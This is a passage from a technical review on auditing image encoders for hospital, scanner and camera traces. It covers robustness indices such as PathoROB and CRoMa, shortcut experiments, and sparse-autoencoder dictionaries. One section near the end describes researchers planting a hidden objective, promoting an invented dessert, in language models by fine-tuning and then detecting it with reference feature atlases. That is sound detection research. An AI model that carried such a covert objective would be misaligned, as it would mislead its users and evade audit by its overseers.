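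De Jong and colleagues tested the robustness of ten pathology encoders on about 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five centres. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, with 1.2. Its predecessor Virchow and UNI2-h both scored 0.93, and UNI scored 0.88. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, less than the older Phikon's 0.84, so a newer version is not always more robust. Linear classifiers predicted the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy for all ten encoders. De Jong and colleagues report five-fold cross-validation but do not say whether they kept patches from one slide together, so the classifiers may have been more accurate because they recognised slides. Kömen and colleagues separated patients and still found strong traces of the centre, so the encoders probably do capture it.

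The ratio would stay finite even for an encoder that responds only to biology, although De Jong and colleagues write that it would go to infinity, because some neighbours would still come from the same centre by chance. With five equally common centres, these would be a fifth of the neighbours, and the index would be 5. The score for completely random vectors depends on the collection. With two diseases and ten centres, all equally common, it would also be 5, since half the neighbours would share the disease and a tenth the centre. The choice of $k$ can matter too, and *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) uses 25 neighbours instead of 50.

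The same study traced individual errors back to the centre. When a nearest-neighbour classifier misclassifies a patch, the neighbours responsible are those with the wrongly predicted cancer type. If the centre made no difference, about a fifth of these neighbours would come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest of them did.

### PathoROB and its different scale

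De Jong and Kömen then worked together on a larger benchmark, PathoROB, which was introduced in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (*Nature Communications*, June 2026). According to BIFOLD, one of the institutes involved, it contains around 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres and covers 28 biological classes. The researchers tested 20 encoders and could predict the hospital from the representations with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the classifier associated with healthy tissue.

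PathoROB also reports a "robustness index", but with a different formula. As Grisi and colleagues restate it, the index uses only the neighbours that can separate biology from centre:

$$\mathrm{RI} = \frac{SO}{SO + OS}$$

Here $SO$ counts neighbours with the same biological class and another centre, and $OS$ counts neighbours with another class and the same centre. Neighbours that share both or neither are left out, as are patches from the same slide. In the earlier example, the 50 neighbours might divide as follows:

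| | Same centre | Other centre | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cancer type | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Other cancer type | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 10 | 50 |

The 2025 ratio is 30/40 = 0.75, while the PathoROB index is 6/(6 + 16), or about 0.27. The totals of 30 and 40 do not determine the PathoROB index, which could be anywhere from 0 to 0.33 depending on how many neighbours share both cancer type and centre. For a given set of neighbours, though, both measures always show the same influence as stronger, because the ratio exceeds 1, and the PathoROB index exceeds 0.5, exactly when $SO$ is larger than $OS$.

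Ebbert and Della Corte give the range of PathoROB scores as 0.463 to 0.877, taken from an earlier version of the study. The PathoROB index cannot exceed 1, and scores above 0.5 mostly mean that biology dominates, so 0.877 is not a worse result than Virchow2's 1.2 in 2025, which is on a different scale. Scores cannot be converted between the two scales without the full counts, and the studies also used different images and values of $k$. In PathoROB, $k$ is the median over encoders of the value at which each encoder's neighbours best predict the biological class.

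Random vectors would not always score 0.5, either. One PathoROB collection has six kinds of oesophageal tissue from three sources, all equally common. Random vectors would score about 0.29 on it, because a neighbour is more likely to share a sample's source than its tissue type.

### What CRoMa adds

Counting within a fixed neighbourhood discards many images. In PathoROB's lymph-node collection of 20,400 patches, $k$ was 11. For most patches, all 11 neighbours shared the patch's class and hospital, so the patch contributed nothing to the index. Grisi and colleagues found that 10% to 46% of patches contributed, depending on the encoder, and that the first informative neighbour typically came at about rank 149. Two encoders' scores can therefore be based on different sets of patches.

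Their alternative, the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin (CRoMa), searches outwards from each patch until it has found the five nearest neighbours of each informative type, and then compares their average distances:

$$\mathrm{CRoMa}(i) = \frac{d^{OS}(i) - d^{SO}(i)}{d^{OS}(i) + d^{SO}(i)}$$

If a patch is on average 0.2 away from patches with the same biology from another hospital, and 0.3 away from patches with different biology from the same hospital, its margin is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. A positive margin means the patch is closer on average to those that share its biology than to those that share its hospital, and a negative margin means the reverse.

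On the lymph-node patches, 13 of the 20 pathology encoders had a positive median margin. The medians ranged from −0.44 for Hibou-L to 0.20 for Virchow2 and CONCH, an encoder trained on images with captions. Because every patch has a score, an auditor can examine the distribution as well as the median. The margin was zero or less for 12.9% of patches with Virchow2 and 22.5% with CONCH, although their medians were equal. For all 20 encoders, the worst tenth of patches had a negative average margin.

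Newer encoders score better. The software's page, *croma*, ranks an encoder called Mascaret first. On the lymph nodes, its median was 0.29 and its worst tenth averaged −0.02. On the oesophageal tissue, its worst tenth averaged 0.01, just above neutral.

CRoMa helps less with ranking encoders than its more careful design might suggest. On the lymph nodes, its ranking correlated at 0.95 with that of the PathoROB index. A simple nearest-neighbour prediction of the hospital also gave almost the same order, with a correlation of −0.94. CRoMa is mainly useful for showing which patches are at risk, for instance whether they come mostly from one hospital or one kind of tumour. Grisi and colleagues propose this use but have not yet demonstrated it.

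All these scores depend on both the encoder and the biological label. In a separate test with whole prostate slides, one of four encoders had a positive median score when the label was cancer or no cancer. When the labels were six grade groups, all four medians were negative. The finer labels may not be the only reason, because the slides also differed between the tests, but similar grades are presumably harder to separate than cancer and healthy tissue. An auditor should therefore use labels that make the distinctions the planned task requires.

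The tests also miss any nuisance variable that nobody recorded. A hospital label combines staining, scanning and tissue preparation, so auditors cannot tell from a poor score which of them is responsible.

### When the trace misleads a classifier

Kömen and colleagues tested whether a hospital trace harms a classifier that learns its own weights. They trained linear classifiers to recognise tumours in 30,000 lymph-node patches from two hospitals and varied how strongly tumour status correlated with hospital. In one training set, five sixths of the patches from one hospital showed tumours, compared with one sixth from the other. A classifier that used only the hospital trace would be right on 25,000 of these patches. In the test set, all tumour patches came from the hospital that had mostly supplied normal tissue, and all normal patches came from the other, so the same classifier would get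 every patch wrong.

With balanced training data, accuracy was above 90%. It dropped markedly with the five-sixths set, and when tumour and hospital coincided completely in training, it fell below the 50% expected from guessing. In that last case, the classifier could have fitted the training labels using either tumour or hospital, so the result shows that hospital was easier to use in the representation.

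Grisi and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment with 20 encoders and three collections. They measured the loss as a share of the accuracy above chance, because on a two-way task a fall from 60% to 50% removes everything the classifier had learned, while a larger fall, from 95% to 79%, removes only about a third. Encoders with higher CRoMa medians lost less, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93. The PathoROB index predicted the losses about as well, at 0.86 to 0.92. For patches from hospitals not in the training data, the correlations for CRoMa were lower, at 0.64 to 0.85, perhaps because new hospitals bring difficulties unrelated to the shortcut.

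A strong trace does not always mean poor results, because an encoder can represent both the hospital and the disease more clearly than earlier encoders do. Among the seven encoders that Ebbert and Della Corte tested, HistoEncoder's representations identified the slide most accurately, at 90.3%, but it was also the best at grading patches from unseen slides, at 59.7%. Kömen and colleagues found that the newer encoders UNI and Virchow were more robust to moderately biased training sets than an older one, although the hospital was easier to identify from their representations.

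Studies that deliberately alter staining or scanning also suggest a less severe problem. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours and found encouraging robustness in several foundation models, particularly when training included a few slides with varied stains. Accuracy is still a poor guide to robustness. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* simulated stain changes for 306 classifiers of a genetic tumour marker and found only a weak correlation (−0.28) between a classifier's accuracy and its measured response to the changes. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised the average PathoROB index across ten encoders from 0.72 to 0.87.

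### Traces of cameras and compression

Photographs carry similar traces. Ramos and colleagues tested 47 general image encoders, some trained with class labels, some on images alone (self-supervised) and some on images with captions. They re-saved ImageNet photographs with one of six JPEG settings, all of fairly high quality, and trained linear probes to identify the setting. Probes on caption-trained encoders could exceed 80% accuracy, compared with 17% by chance. Self-supervised encoders generally gave the lowest accuracy.

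A photograph's nearest neighbours also tended to come from the same kind of camera, either a smartphone or another type. With one CLIP model, 70.0% of the ten nearest neighbours matched the photograph in this way, compared with 54.1% for a DINOv2 model. No part of these photographs was covered, so some of the matches may reflect what people photograph with their phones.

To measure the effect on a task, Ramos and colleagues used nearest neighbours to classify the subject of a photograph under two arrangements of the JPEG settings. In the helpful arrangement, the training photographs of the correct class had the same setting as the test photograph, and all others had a different one. In the misleading arrangement, only the photographs of wrong classes shared its setting. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, define distraction as the difference in accuracy:

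$$\Delta = \left|A_{\text{helpful}} - A_{\text{misleading}}\right|$$

They define metadata prediction as the accuracy of a probe that predicts the setting itself. It measures what the representation contains, while distraction measures what affects the task.

For example, suppose two photographs taken in different settings have a similarity of 0.80 if they show the same object and 0.70 if they show different objects. If a matching setting adds 0.15, a photograph of the wrong object in the matching setting reaches 0.85 and ranks above the correct object in a different setting. If the correct object has the matching setting instead, it reaches 0.95 and ranks well ahead.

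A common robustness test would miss this weakness, which appears when the test photograph shares its setting with training photographs of the wrong object. When all training photographs had one setting and the test photograph another, accuracy was typically only slightly below normal. In the example, no training photograph would get the extra 0.15, so the correct object would still come first.

Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They then tested how well encoders could match a picture to its partner among other pictures. Every encoder did worse when the other pictures were from the same type of camera as the picture being matched. In some cases, the partner ranked first almost every time when the other pictures were from a different type of camera, but less than 85% of the time when they were from the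 same type. The differences were largest for caption-trained encoders.

### Strengthening and weakening the link in the training data

Stojnić and colleagues suspected that encoders learn these traces because the traces help predict an image's content. In a large web collection, for example, photographs with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than those with captions about plots of land. An encoder trained to match images to captions can therefore use traces of focal length to make the match.

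To test this, they trained a ResNet-50 repeatedly on ImageNet with class labels. They defined 22 JPEG settings and assigned one to each class. Each image received its class's setting with probability $p$ and a random one otherwise. At $p = 0$ the setting is unrelated to the class, and at $p = 100\%$ every image of a class has the same setting.

At $p = 0$, a probe predicted the JPEG setting barely better than chance. As $p$ rose, both metadata prediction and distraction increased. The encoder also became more sensitive to resizing and to the camera's manufacturer, although only compression had been tied to the classes. When the link was strong, accuracy fell on ordinary test photographs and rose on those with the same artificial link, because the encoder had learned to recognise compression in place of some of the content.

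This is good evidence that the link causes the sensitivity, because the images, the network and the 22 settings were the same throughout. A probe did better on the encoder trained normally on ImageNet than on the one with $p = 0$, which suggests that ImageNet contains a natural link between compression and content. This evidence is weaker, because at $p = 0$ the researchers had also re-saved every image at a random setting, and random alterations can reduce sensitivity by themselves.

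Camera settings can't be reassigned after a picture is taken, so Stojnić and colleagues varied their link to image content by selecting images. They drew three sets of 6.4 million captioned photographs from a public web collection. The association between camera settings and caption topics, measured by Cramér's V from 0 (independence) to 1 (complete association), was 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396 in the three sets. Encoders trained with CLIP's method on the set with the strongest link had the most distraction. Those trained on the set with the weakest link tended to have the least, and they recognized content best. Metadata prediction showed no clear pattern across the sets, so a probe alone would have missed the effect.

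### Training data or training method

Ramos and colleagues had earlier suggested that the training method affects how well an encoder retains these traces. Self-supervised methods such as DINOv2's heavily distort colours and blur images during training, which damages the traces, while CLIP's method hardly distorts images. They trained a CLIP-type model on the same collection with and without these distortions. The distortions greatly reduced the traces of compression and other processing, and reduced the camera traces less consistently. Since the images and captions were the same, the training method must matter. SigLIP, a caption-trained encoder, is an exception. It retains less information about JPEG settings than its relatives, although its training has no heavy distortions.

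Stojnić and colleagues found the same effect in a ResNet-50 trained on unaltered ImageNet with class labels. All figures in the table are percentages or percentage points:

| Measure | Standard training | With colour changes and blur |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy for JPEG setting | 37.3 | 30.7 |
| Distraction by JPEG setting | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Distraction by resizing | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Distraction by camera type | 3.5 | 1.6 |
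| Recognition of content | 78.2 | 77.3 |

Distraction roughly halved, at a cost of 0.9 points in recognition.

The two explanations are compatible. A link in the data makes the trace useful for predicting labels or captions, and the training method determines how much of the trace the encoder can still detect and whether using it lowers the loss. Strengthening the link under a fixed training method increases the encoder's sensitivity to the trace, while heavy distortion reduces that sensitivity even if the data don't change. No experiment has varied both together, so their relative importance is unknown. The experiments that strengthened the link changed the data without changing the training method, which the comparison of CLIP and SimCLR in the previous section did not do.

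Self-supervised encoders can benefit from camera traces even when camera and content are unrelated. Two crops of one photograph come from the same camera, so camera noise helps to match them. Stojnić and colleagues give this as the reason why such encoders are less sensitive to these traces but not immune. If they are right, balancing cameras across topics would help little and stronger distortions would be the better remedy, though nobody appears to have tested this.

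Results in pathology suggest that the training method alone does not determine how strongly an encoder reflects the source of its images. Most pathology encoders are self-supervised, yet many strongly organise images by hospital. BIFOLD lists encoders trained on images with text among the most robust, the reverse of the order found for photographs. Perhaps captions of tissue images describe the disease and rarely correlate with the hospital's staining, while the usual distortions in self-supervised training are too mild to hide a stain. But CONCH also learned from published and educational images, which probably come from many laboratories, so its robustness may not be due to its captions.

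## Splitting a representation into named features

The tests for hospital and camera traces need a record of the hospital or camera, so they miss any influence that nobody recorded. A sparse autoencoder, which needs no such record, is a small network that rewrites a representation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. An auditor can then work out what each entry responds to and name it. If one entry is active only on scans with a printed marker, the representation encodes the marker, and the auditor can discover this without having suspected it.

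### A dictionary larger than the vector

Each dictionary feature $k$ is a direction $v_k$ of length 1 in the space of representations. For a representation $h$ of $d$ numbers, the first half of the autoencoder computes an amount $u_k$ for each of the $K$ features, and the second half adds the directions back up:

$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(W(h - b) + c), \qquad \hat{h} = b + \sum_{k=1}^{K} u_k v_k$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and training sets $W$, $b$, $c$ and the directions. $K$ is larger than $d$, so many different combinations of features could reproduce the same vector. Training favours combinations with small amounts, most of them zero, by lowering

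$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{k} u_k$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty for using features. *EXPOSE* (Witte, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) uses this version. Other versions replace the penalty with a limit on the number of features used. TopK autoencoders keep a fixed number of the largest amounts for each input and set the rest to zero. BatchTopK autoencoders apply the limit on average over a batch, so a complicated image can use more features than a simple one.

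Suppose an encoder outputs three numbers and the dictionary has four entries: fish (1, 0, 0), person (0, 1, 0), boat (0, 0, 1) and watermark (0.6, 0, 0.8). A photograph has the vector (3.1, 2, 3.9). With $b = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, two possible descriptions compare as follows:

| Description | Squared error | Sum of amounts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 fish + 2 person + 3.9 boat | 0 | 9 | 0.90 |
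| 2 person + 5 watermark | 0.02 | 7 | 0.72 |

The second description reconstructs the vector as (3, 2, 4), which is slightly wrong, but it has the lower loss because it uses only two entries. Someone who read the coordinates one at a time would conclude that the photograph showed a fish and a boat. They would miss the watermark, which has no coordinate of its own and can be found only by using the dictionary.

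The features also do not depend on which rotation the encoder learned, because rotating all the representations and directions together leaves the amounts and the loss unchanged.

Training the autoencoder requires no labels. Researchers run the frozen encoder over a large collection once, store the vectors and fit the autoencoder to them. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) did this with 909,873 CT and MRI slices and two encoders, the biomedical BiomedParse and the general-purpose DINOv3. Their largest dictionaries had 8,192 features, for representations of 1,536 and 1,024 numbers. The trained autoencoder gives a short list of active features for each image and, for each still unnamed feature, a list of the images where it is most active.

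### How features get names, and how the names go wrong

Features are usually named from the inputs that activate them most strongly. A person can look at these inputs and decide what they share, software can match them to words in the embedding space of a model such as CLIP, or a language model can write a description.

Wesp and colleagues used a language model that also accepts images to describe each feature. From the 20 images on which a feature was most active, they picked the five least alike, so that the description would have to cover all of them. The model wrote the description from these five images and details such as the scan type and body region. A second copy of the model was then given the same images and ranked five descriptions, four of which belonged to other features. It ranked the correct description first for 83 of 100 DINOv3 features and 70 of 100 BiomedParse features,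 compared with an expected 20 of 100 from random guessing.

This test is fairly easy to pass. The four wrong descriptions came from randomly chosen features, so a judge could often rule them out by the organ or type of scan alone. The judge also saw the same images that were used to write the description. A harder test would use the description to predict which new images activate the feature.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found names that would fail such a test, although the errors can't be detected from the names alone. One feature in a language model identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, so its automatic description, "names of researchers and scientific authors", was wrong. Another feature's description, "mentions of living rooms", was right for English text but too broad. When the researchers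 translated the test sentences into French, the feature's AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.64, and it did not activate on the French phrase at all.

Sometimes the examples that activate a component fit more than one name. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical collection of text in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A component that is active on all of them could represent "doctor" or "male", and the difference matters to someone checking a translation system for bias. They would need text with female doctors or men in other jobs to tell which name is right. An auditor of an X-ray model has the same problem if every scan with a chest drain also shows a collapsed lung.

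### Ten features for anatomy

The main measure of a sparse autoencoder's accuracy is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the representations that its reconstructions reproduce. Wesp and colleagues compared $R^2$ with how well classifiers recognised anatomy from the features. They also trained autoencoders on the representations of an untrained BiomedParse network with random weights. The ranges below cover 32 autoencoder settings per encoder, and the values marked "about" are calculated from the reported percentages.

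| Measure | BiomedParse | DINOv3 | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ | 0.890–0.941 | 0.649–0.841 | 0.587–0.915 |
| AUROC, full representation | 0.907 | 0.912 | not given |
| AUROC, dictionary features | about 0.82 | about 0.85 | 0.606–0.651 |
| AUROC, ten features | about 0.80 | about 0.75 | not given |

An autoencoder can reconstruct a meaningless representation well, since $R^2$ reached 0.915 for the untrained network. DINOv3 had a lower $R^2$ than BiomedParse but supported slightly better classifiers. An auditor should therefore not take a high $R^2$ as evidence that the features are meaningful.

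Wesp and colleagues report that ten features, out of more than a thousand, recover 87.8% of BiomedParse's AUROC and 82.4% of DINOv3's. Random guessing, with an AUROC of 0.5, would recover 55%. Measured from chance instead, the ten features keep about 73% of the full representation's performance for BiomedParse and about 61% for DINOv3, which is still a lot for so few features.

Their method of choosing which features to name is less suited to an audit. They named the 100 features with the highest scores, where a feature scores high if the ten images on which it is most active show the same few organs. A feature for a scanner or a printed label would be active on images of many different organs, so it would score low and probably stay unnamed. The scans also showed only normal anatomy, so the results cannot show whether signs of disease have their own features.

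### Scanner features in pathology

An auditor with some record of how images were made can use it to rank the features. Witte and colleagues had 8,141 samples of prostate tissue, with two images of each made under different protocols. They encoded the images with H0-mini, a compact pathology encoder, and turned the 768 numbers it outputs for each image into 3,840 features. They then trained a linear classifier on these features to tell the protocols apart, and ranked the features by their weights in the classifier.

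The features with the largest weights were often active on the same piece of tissue in both pictures, and some were active on the empty background. The protocols differed in how strongly they activated the features. Someone naming these features from their top images would therefore have described a kind of tissue and missed the link to the scanner, which the paired pictures showed.

To test whether the features mattered, the researchers set the highest-ranked ones to zero and trained a classifier on ScanA alone to predict whether the cancer would return within five years. (A later section covers such edits.) The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over the two protocols and over four further variations in tissue preparation and scanning not used in training.

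| Input to the classifier | ScanA and ScanB | Four unseen variations |
|---|---|---|
| Original representation | 68.4 | 61.4 |
| All 3,840 features | 69.3 | 60.9 |
| Without the 256 top scanner features | 69.6 | 61.0 |
| Without the 3,500 top scanner features | 69.2 | 62.2 |

The gains are small. On the unseen variations, masking helped only when it removed 3,500 features, nine tenths of the dictionary, and it is hard to argue that all of these are scanner features. The classifier may also have generalised better because it had fewer inputs to overfit to. On thinly cut tissue, one of the unseen variations, it did worse than with the original representation (58.6 against 60.5).

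Other evidence for separate scanner features is somewhat better. As Witte and colleagues masked more of these features, a sample's nearest neighbours reflected relapse more and the protocol less, while masking up to about a thousand random features changed little. The features with large weights for relapse also mostly differed from those with large weights for the protocol. Information about relapse is therefore at least partly separate from information about the protocol in this dictionary, for one encoder and one pair of protocols.

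### A language model as judge of X-ray features

If the nuisance was not recorded, someone has to judge from the features alone which are suspicious. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, gave this job to a language model, Claude Opus 5.5. The downstream task was to recognise pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, which is clearly visible on the image, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease.

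The researchers chose 1,152 training X-rays that showed either both pneumothorax and a drain or neither, so the presence of a drain perfectly predicted pneumothorax. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on the outputs of RAD-DINO, a frozen radiology encoder, and kept the 120 features that best separated the two groups. The language model scored each of these from 0 to 10 without access to drain labels. In one version, it scored whether the feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line, and gave 24 features at least 8. In the other, it scored whether the feature marked anything that was not itself evidence of pneumothorax, and gave 38 features at least 8.

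Both versions of the question turned up Feature 216, which the model described as a chest drain crossing the lung. The broader version also turned up heart-monitoring leads, text printed along the top edge and black padding at the bottom. Nobody had told the model to look for printed text or padding.

The researchers checked the drain features using 600 other X-rays with drain labels. The labels gave them one direction in the representation, from the average X-ray without a drain to the average X-ray with one. Separately, they sorted the same X-rays using the chosen features and derived an eight-dimensional subspace from the differences. This subspace contained nearly all of the labelled direction, which had length 1 and a projection onto the subspace of length 0.98. A randomly oriented subspace of the same dimension would give about 0.10, though this comparison is lenient because representations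 vary much more in some directions than in others.

A classifier trained on these X-rays was right for only 33.3% of patients in its worst group, compared with 56.0% for one trained on balanced data. Corrections based on the language model's choices closed this gap in several cases. Each group has only 25 test patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points, and small differences between the corrections mean little.

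The procedure depends on knowing the task, which limits its use in audits that take place before anyone has chosen one. Fel and colleagues used the diagnosis to reduce 12,288 features to 120, and the second question they put to the language model also mentioned the disease. For a system that checks whether a drain is in the right place, the 24 tube features would be the ones to keep. An auditor without a task could still ask the language model to describe the features, but not to separate evidence from distraction.

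### SemanticLens

An auditor often wants to know whether a dictionary contains a particular feature, such as a response to watermarks, but a dictionary with thousands of features is too long to read. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes how to make a model's components searchable by placing them in the representation space of a second model. A component can be a single neuron, as in the paper's experiments, or a dictionary feature.

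For each component $k$, the software finds the images on which it is most active and crops them to the relevant part. The second model $F$, usually a version of CLIP, encodes the crops, and the average of these vectors represents the component:

$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{|E_k|} \sum_{x \in E_k} F(x)$$

Here $E_k$ is the set of crops, and about 30 were enough for ImageNet. Since CLIP places text and images in the same space, an auditor can type "watermark" and rank the components by the cosine similarity between $\vartheta_k$ and the vector for that word. The software subtracts the similarity to an empty prompt so that components that resemble any text do not rank highest. Labelling works the same way with a list of words, and a component stays unlabelled if no word matches it better than the empty prompt.

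Dreyer and colleagues searched a ResNet-50 classifier for "watermark" and found neurons that respond to watermarks and other text over images. For the class "ox", they labelled neurons using a list of words, then inspected the important neurons that were left unlabelled. These responded to people in India, palm trees and watermarks, all of which appear with oxen in the training photographs. An auditor should therefore pay close attention to unlabelled components, because the list includes only what someone thought of. In a separate check of 26 classes, the classifier used spurious or background features for every class.

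The researchers also examined a classifier for melanoma, a skin cancer. For the second model, they used a version of CLIP trained on images of skin lesions, and they took the list of expected signs from dermatologists' guidelines. Some neurons matched those signs, such as a blue-white veil over the lesion. Others matched the scale bar of a ruler, blue sticking plasters and reddened skin. The classifier relied heavily on plasters and red skin as evidence against melanoma.

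Two models can be compared by finding each component's closest counterpart in the other model and averaging the similarities:

$$S_{M \to N} = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{k \in M} \max_{j \in N} s(\vartheta_k, \vartheta_j)$$

Suppose model $M$ has a fish component and a watermark component, and model $N$ has only a fish component. If the two fish components have a similarity of 0.9, and $M$'s watermark component has a similarity of 0.2 to $N$'s fish component, then $S_{M \to N}$ is 0.55 and $S_{N \to M}$ is 0.9. An auditor can tell from the lower score that $M$ contains something $N$ lacks, and can identify it by finding the component with the poor match.

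All of this depends on the second model, which may have flaws. CLIP responds strongly to lettering, as earlier sections described, so if a component responds to white plastic and its crops happen to include plastic signs, its average vector may end up near the words on the signs. The second model can also miss a distinction, which is harder to notice. If it gives nearly the same vector to tissue from two scanners, a component that distinguishes the scanners will look like a tissue component, and no search for "scanner" will find it. Using CLIP to audit CLIP is even riskier, because the tool would have the same flaws as the model being audited.

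Dreyer and colleagues did not test for such errors directly. In their user studies, their automatic measures of the clarity and similarity of components correlated with people's judgements at above 0.74. For similarity, the agreement depended on the second model, and newer versions of CLIP generally did better. Agreement with people is a limited safeguard, since people also cannot see the difference between two scanners. Repeating a search with a differently trained second model, such as a specialised medical one, would at least show which labels depend on the choice of second model.

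### Reference atlases for language models

Each new model normally needs a new dictionary and new feature names. To avoid this, Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, train one dictionary on several known models together and name its features once. For a given text, the dictionary takes in all the known models' internal activations and produces one shared list of feature amounts, $z(x)$. Each known model has its own set of directions for turning these amounts back into its activations.

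To add a new model, the auditor keeps $z(x)$ fixed and fits only a linear map $D$ from the shared amounts to the new model's activations $h(x)$. This divides the activations into two parts:

$$h(x) = D\,z(x) + r(x)$$

The first part uses features that already have names, and the size of a feature's direction in $D$ shows how strongly the new model uses that feature. The remainder $r(x)$ is what the known models' features cannot account for. A second, smaller autoencoder splits this remainder into new features, which need new names. The shared amounts come from the known models, not the new one, so an auditor has to run all the known models on every text.

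Wu and Che used five language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained an atlas of 65,536 features on four of them and held out the fifth, which was Mistral in one run and Qwen in the other. The atlas left 59% of the variance unexplained for Mistral and 73% for Qwen. Qwen's figure was high partly because the other four models cover it poorly. In the atlas that included Qwen, the figure was 53%.

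They then used a small amount of additional training to plant hidden objectives in the new models, such as promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse. They ranked the remainder's features by how much more active they were on prompts that brought out the objective than on ordinary prompts. The feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. On Mistral, the highest-ranked relevant feature was 12th for an ordinary sparse autoencoder and ninth for a dictionary trained jointly on Mistral and one other model.

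This result suggests that removing the familiar features first makes an unusual one easier to find. But the prompts had already made the model talk about the dessert, so the auditors knew there was something to explain. Auditors looking for an unknown objective would first have to find such prompts.

Wu and Che also warn that a flaw shared by all the known models will look normal. The remainder shows only what is unusual about a model, so the flaw would not appear there. The atlas might still have a feature for it, under a name that an attentive reader would question. If the reference models are flawed, what is unusual about a new model could even be an improvement.

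### Where simple probes do as well

If dictionary features correspond to the concepts a model uses, classifiers built on a few of them should do well, especially when data is scarce or noisy. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no text classification tasks, such as detecting logical entailment and identifying front-page headlines. They compared classifiers trained on dictionary features from the language model Gemma 2 with standard classifiers, such as linear probes, trained on the original activations.

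For each task, they tried every available method, picked the one that did best on validation data and used it on new data. With enough balanced data, they picked the dictionary features for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including these features as an option made the average result slightly worse. The results were similar with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. On deliberately altered test data, the features often did worse than a linear probe.

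Dictionary features combined across all the words of a text appeared to have an advantage because they were compared with a weak probe. They outperformed a probe that used only the last word on 19.6% of the tasks tested, but outperformed a better probe that also used the whole text on 8.7%.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result on detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. Linear probes were nearly perfect, even on new kinds of disguised request. Single features could not fit the training data. Sets of about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the probes on the new kinds of request. The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool.

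These tests measure something different from what an audit needs. A linear probe requires labels for what it detects, and an auditor uses a dictionary when there are no labels. Both studies include evidence that dictionaries help in that situation. Smith and colleagues used dictionaries to find that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with brackets, and corrected the data. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a punctuation feature could distinguish human from AI-written text in one collection, because the AI texts more often ended with a full stop.

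They also showed that this can be done without the dictionary. They trained an ordinary probe to separate the two kinds of text, then ran it on a large collection of other text, where it too was most active on punctuation. The probe needed labels for the two kinds of text, but not for punctuation. An auditor who already has a task and labels can therefore start with this simpler method. A dictionary's remaining advantage is that it separates several cues that the probe mixes into one score.

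### Random dictionaries and changing features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether learning the dictionary matters by comparing fully trained autoencoders with versions whose directions or patterns of activity they had constrained to random values. The random versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 on classification with few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on edits to the model's behaviour. Wesp and colleagues' control instead used a random encoder and a learned dictionary, and its features were far less useful. The two studies used different models and tests, but together they suggest that much of what these scores measure comes from the encoder and rather little from learning the dictionary.

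Synthetic data allow a stricter test, because the researchers know the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* examined four types of autoencoder, and three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

If a dictionary listed an encoder's true features, training the dictionary again should give the same list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting values and found that two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for the language model Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Autoencoders trained with a sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK ones.

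In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often individual features reappear across training runs. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the small language model GPT-2 and counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the runs, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. The 75% and 30% figures don't contradict each other because they come from different models and dictionary sizes.

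Removing the unstable features had little effect on the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. The unstable features were active on 0.18% of words or word pieces, compared with 0.44% for stable features, and their descriptions more often mentioned surface details such as capital letters, punctuation or fragments of words.

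A marker that one hospital prints on its scans is also a rare surface detail. Nobody appears to have tested whether image encoders behave like GPT-2 in this respect, but if they do, the features an auditor most wants to find may be among the least reproducible.

Taken together, the unstable features of different runs occupied largely the same subspace, which each run divided differently, so the instability is not simply noise. An auditor can therefore train several autoencoders and trust a feature more if it recurs. It is safer to name features that don't recur as a group than individually. Gerasimov and colleagues also built a dictionary from the features that recurred most often across runs, and after brief further training it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one.

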